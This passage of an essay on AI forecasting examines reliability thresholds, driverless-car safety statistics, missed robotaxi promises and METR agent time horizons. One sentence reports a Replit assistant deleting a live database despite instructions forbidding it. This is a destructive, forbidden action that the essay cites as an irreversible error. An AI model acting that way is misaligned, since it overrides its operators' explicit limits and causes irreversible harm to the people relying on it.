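Someone who watched the system for a few dozen steps could hardly tell these rows apart. Yet raising the success rate on the whole task from 80% to 99% requires making mistakes 22 times less often.

The calculation assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next, as does LeCun's argument that long answers must go wrong. Real errors often cluster. For example, an agent might misunderstand one job in ten and get 10% of the steps wrong on that job, but make no mistakes on the other nine. Its average success rate per step would be 99%, yet it would finish about 90% of its jobs.

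Error correction also raises the success rate. If a system with a 1% error rate notices nine in ten of its mistakes and redoes those steps, only about 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it finishes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. A programming agent can do this by running tests after each change. Some mistakes cannot be undone, however. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

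### The long tail

The long tail is the many rare situations that together cause a large share of a system's failures. Suppose 1,000 kinds of road situation still cause a driverless car to fail, and each comes up once every 10 million miles. The car then fails about once every 10,000 miles. If its developers drive a million test miles, they will encounter about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. Fixing all of those cuts the failure rate by less than a tenth. To encounter 90% of them, the developers would have to drive about 23 million miles.

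Developers see failures in common situations often and fix them early, so the failure rate drops quickly at first. Anyone who extrapolates from that stage will expect a finished product too soon. Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's self-driving software team until 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

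Rare failures also make safety hard to prove. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death and *C* is the required level of confidence, the number of miles without a death is

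n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as they are would have only a 5% chance of having none. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

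That is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates.

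*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's larger estimates, and similar ones from Volvo and the car-technology company Mobileye, for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million, which comes from the binomial distribution.

### What the companies promised

Car and technology companies made many dated promises about driverless cars before anyone had driven such distances.

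| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, began trial rides for the public near Phoenix in 2017, with safety drivers |
| Ford, August 2016 | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Argo AI, the self-driving company Ford had backed, closed in 2022 before any such service began |
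| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Driverless cars provided 0.27% of all US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A hands-free demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
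| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo reported just over 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first paid rides came in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |
| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half of the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla served parts of Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |

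All of these except Brin's were clear overpredictions, mostly by several years, and Brin's depends on whether a ride with a safety driver counts. The table over-represents the boldest predictions, and the speakers had cars, shares or rides to sell. The AI researchers whom Grace's team surveyed in 2016 had less at stake, and they expected AI to drive a truck better than a person by 2027, six years after the dates Ford and Lyft gave.

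Cruise failed in a situation that few engineers would have thought to test. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that public backlash over an inevitable crash could stop the whole industry, but this crash stopped only Cruise.

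### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to a reported 500,000 or more in 2026, in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In California it completed 1.53 million rides in September 2026, its busiest month there. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, points out that nearly half of its miles in the state carry no passenger, so mileage overstates how much people use the service.

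Waymo's safety record covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but the difference in injury crashes is too large for chance to explain. The rates imply about 180 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and more than 1,000 for human drivers over the same distance.

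There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles fell just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million, which it would have passed within weeks at 50 million miles a quarter. But that minimum applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison has to include this one.

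Regulators can bar driverless cars from freeways over a rare type of failure, even if the cars crash far less often than human drivers. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. The state's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing repeated entries into active work zones, as Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market that had them and continued testing there with trained staff at the wheel.

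Tesla's service is much smaller. Its cars had covered 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. The total was nearly two million by the end of September, which Waymo covers in about four days. In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving.

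The growth came more than a year after the first rides. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) suggests that Tesla fully removed supervisors from its fleet in Austin, where the service began, only in August 2026. By November Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless use in Texas and Waymo had registered 1,321, but a registered car may not be carrying passengers (Teslarati, *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026).

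Tesla's promises have also narrowed. The company now says customers' cars may drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones where its robotaxis operate. Those zones cover parts of six metropolitan areas and mostly avoid highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Tesla has told people who bought its self-driving software for cars with an older computer that their hardware can't support unsupervised driving, and it hasn't announced a clear upgrade plan.

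### Did forecasters then expect too little?

Waymo's rides grew tenfold in about two years. The few forecasts that can be compared with this growth don't clearly underpredict it, although earlier missed dates might have made forecasters too cautious.

To meet the LEAP experts' forecast for 2030, driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips must slightly more than double each year. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 150,000 a week in October 2024 to more than 500,000 about a year and a half later, growing at least 2.2-fold a year. That is close to the growth the experts forecast and slightly faster than the public forecast. The comparison uses Waymo's ride count rather than driverless cars' share of trips, and it ends before the freeway suspension.

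The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in January 2018 that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. Waymo operates in 15 markets, so his forecast still holds. Waymo aimed to provide a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. In September it provided about 357,000 a week in California, and at that rate it would need more than 600,000 a week in other states to meet its target. That target may be another overprediction, though a much smaller one than the company's 2018 plan.

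### The year of the agent

Software agents carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as booking travel or changing a program. Many people made remarks like Altman's about agents entering the workforce in 2025, and technology executives widely called 2025 "the year of agents". Companies released agents that year, but few firms let them work unsupervised. Karpathy said in the same interview with Patel that it would be better to speak of the decade of agents.

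Some forecasters who expected fast progress correctly predicted that agents would still be unreliable. The *AI 2027* scenario described agents in mid-2025 that were impressive in selected examples but too unreliable for wide use. The forecast looked only a few months ahead, but it shows that people can expect rapid progress without expecting agents to be dependable soon.

#### Half the time and four times in five

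METR's time horizons show the gap between impressive and dependable performance. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025, old suite) | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025, old suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
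| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026, newer suite) | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5 |

Opus 4.5 had the longer time horizon at a 50% success rate but the shorter one at 80%, so the better model depended on the success rate a user needed. If errors occurred independently at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. The actual ratios are larger because some tasks suit a model and others don't. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

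METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and any broken tasks could skew the result. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives about seven seconds. That figure is nearly useless as a measurement, but it shows that a 50% horizon of almost five hours is weak evidence about how the model would do on work that needs to go right every time.

The 80% horizon grew about sixfold between the old suite's figures for late 2025 and Mythos Preview. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon may not have narrowed, however. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is a lower bound, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a true value of 33 hours would give the same ratio as Opus 4.5. METR finds that both horizons follow similar trends. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months and is 5 to 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80%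 horizon lags nine to fourteen months behind. A forecaster who treats the 50% horizon as a measure of dependable work will therefore be about a year too early, even for a user who accepts one failure in five.

METR changed its task suite again in November 2026, adding longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks whose answers no program could check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable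 Tasks*).

The gap is larger in real work. Naam calculates that projections of METR's 80% horizon are 33 times as long as the tasks that models complete with 80% reliability for staff at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. METR bases its task lengths on the time taken by people new to a project, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert, but that would explain only part of the gap.

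#### Measuring reliability by itself

A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks might always succeed on the same 60%, or it might have a 60% chance on every task. A user can work with the first model by learning which tasks to avoid. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran each task five times and gave it a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run has the same result, even if all of them fail, and 0 if half succeed. The first model would score 1 and the second 0.04.

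They also measured how well agents coped with changed conditions and could tell when they were likely to fail, and how much harm the failures did. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear reactors assess these things separately from average performance. The American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's 165 tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose a great deal, but reliability improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to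 their average accuracy, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

The results come from two benchmarks with one software set-up each, and a language model judged the harm. Another objection is that reliability will improve on its own once agents are capable enough. The consistency score partly supports this, since an agent whose success rate on every task rises from 50% to 95% goes from a score of 0 to 0.81. Accuracy close to 100% therefore produces high consistency, but at lower levels the two can change independently.

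Even a consistent agent may fail badly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and recommends judging everything an agent does, not only the final result. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most common violation in customer service tasks was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare.

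### Does the required success rate set the direction?

If reliability thresholds explain forecasters' errors, we would expect forecasters to underpredict AI where a person or system catches its mistakes and overpredict it where nothing does. Comparing coding assistants with unsupervised agents is a good test because both use the same models for similar mental work. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion before it does harm, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this review for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 84% used or planned to use AI tools, but more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%).

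Revenue at the leading AI companies, much of it from coding tools, grew faster than almost every group of forecasters expected. This is only indirect evidence about coding assistants, since none of the scored forecasts covers their use alone. Executives overpredicted both unsupervised agents, which arrived later than promised, and AI coding. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but this did not happen across the industry.

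The table applies the test to other cases.

| Use or milestone | What catches a mistake | Direction of the forecast error | Fits the threshold explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | A quick check of the answer | Underprediction | Yes |
| Revenue from AI tools | Usually the person using the tool | Underprediction | Yes |
| Driverless taxis | Nothing, at speed | Overprediction | Yes |
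| Reading scans without a radiologist | Nothing, until the patient gets worse | Overprediction | Yes |
| A fivefold cut in hallucinations by mid-2025 | The reader, sometimes | Overprediction | Yes |
| Speed of experienced programmers using AI in early 2025 | The programmer | Overprediction | No |
| Folding laundry | Anyone who looks at the shirt | Overprediction | No |
| Beating people at Angry Birds | Nothing is at stake | Overprediction | No |

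The programmers' result suggests that a low threshold makes a tool easy to adopt without making it useful. People can check an unreliable assistant's work, but checking takes time. Forecasters could therefore underpredict how many people would buy coding tools and overpredict how much those tools would help.

A reliability threshold can't explain why robots were late to fold laundry, because a badly folded shirt does no damage. The difficulty of physical work is a better explanation. For Angry Birds, which is neither physical nor risky, limits on practice and the lack of commercial interest matter more.

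Forecasters don't always overpredict when the required success rate is higher. The LEAP public's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon, for example, was too low. But a driverless taxi must succeed far more than 80% of the time, and METR measured the horizon on tasks that a program could check.

Executives made most of the famous forecasts about cars and agents, so it remains hard to tell whether those forecasts were too optimistic because of the forecasters' motives or because the tasks demanded so much reliability. The best evidence that motives aren't the whole explanation is the Metaculus question on hallucination, where most forecasters presumably had nothing to sell and were still too optimistic. The LEAP experts' 2030 forecast for driverless cars may provide a second test. The experts have less to gain than Ford or Tesla had, and the task demands high reliability because a single failure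 in a construction zone can close the freeways.
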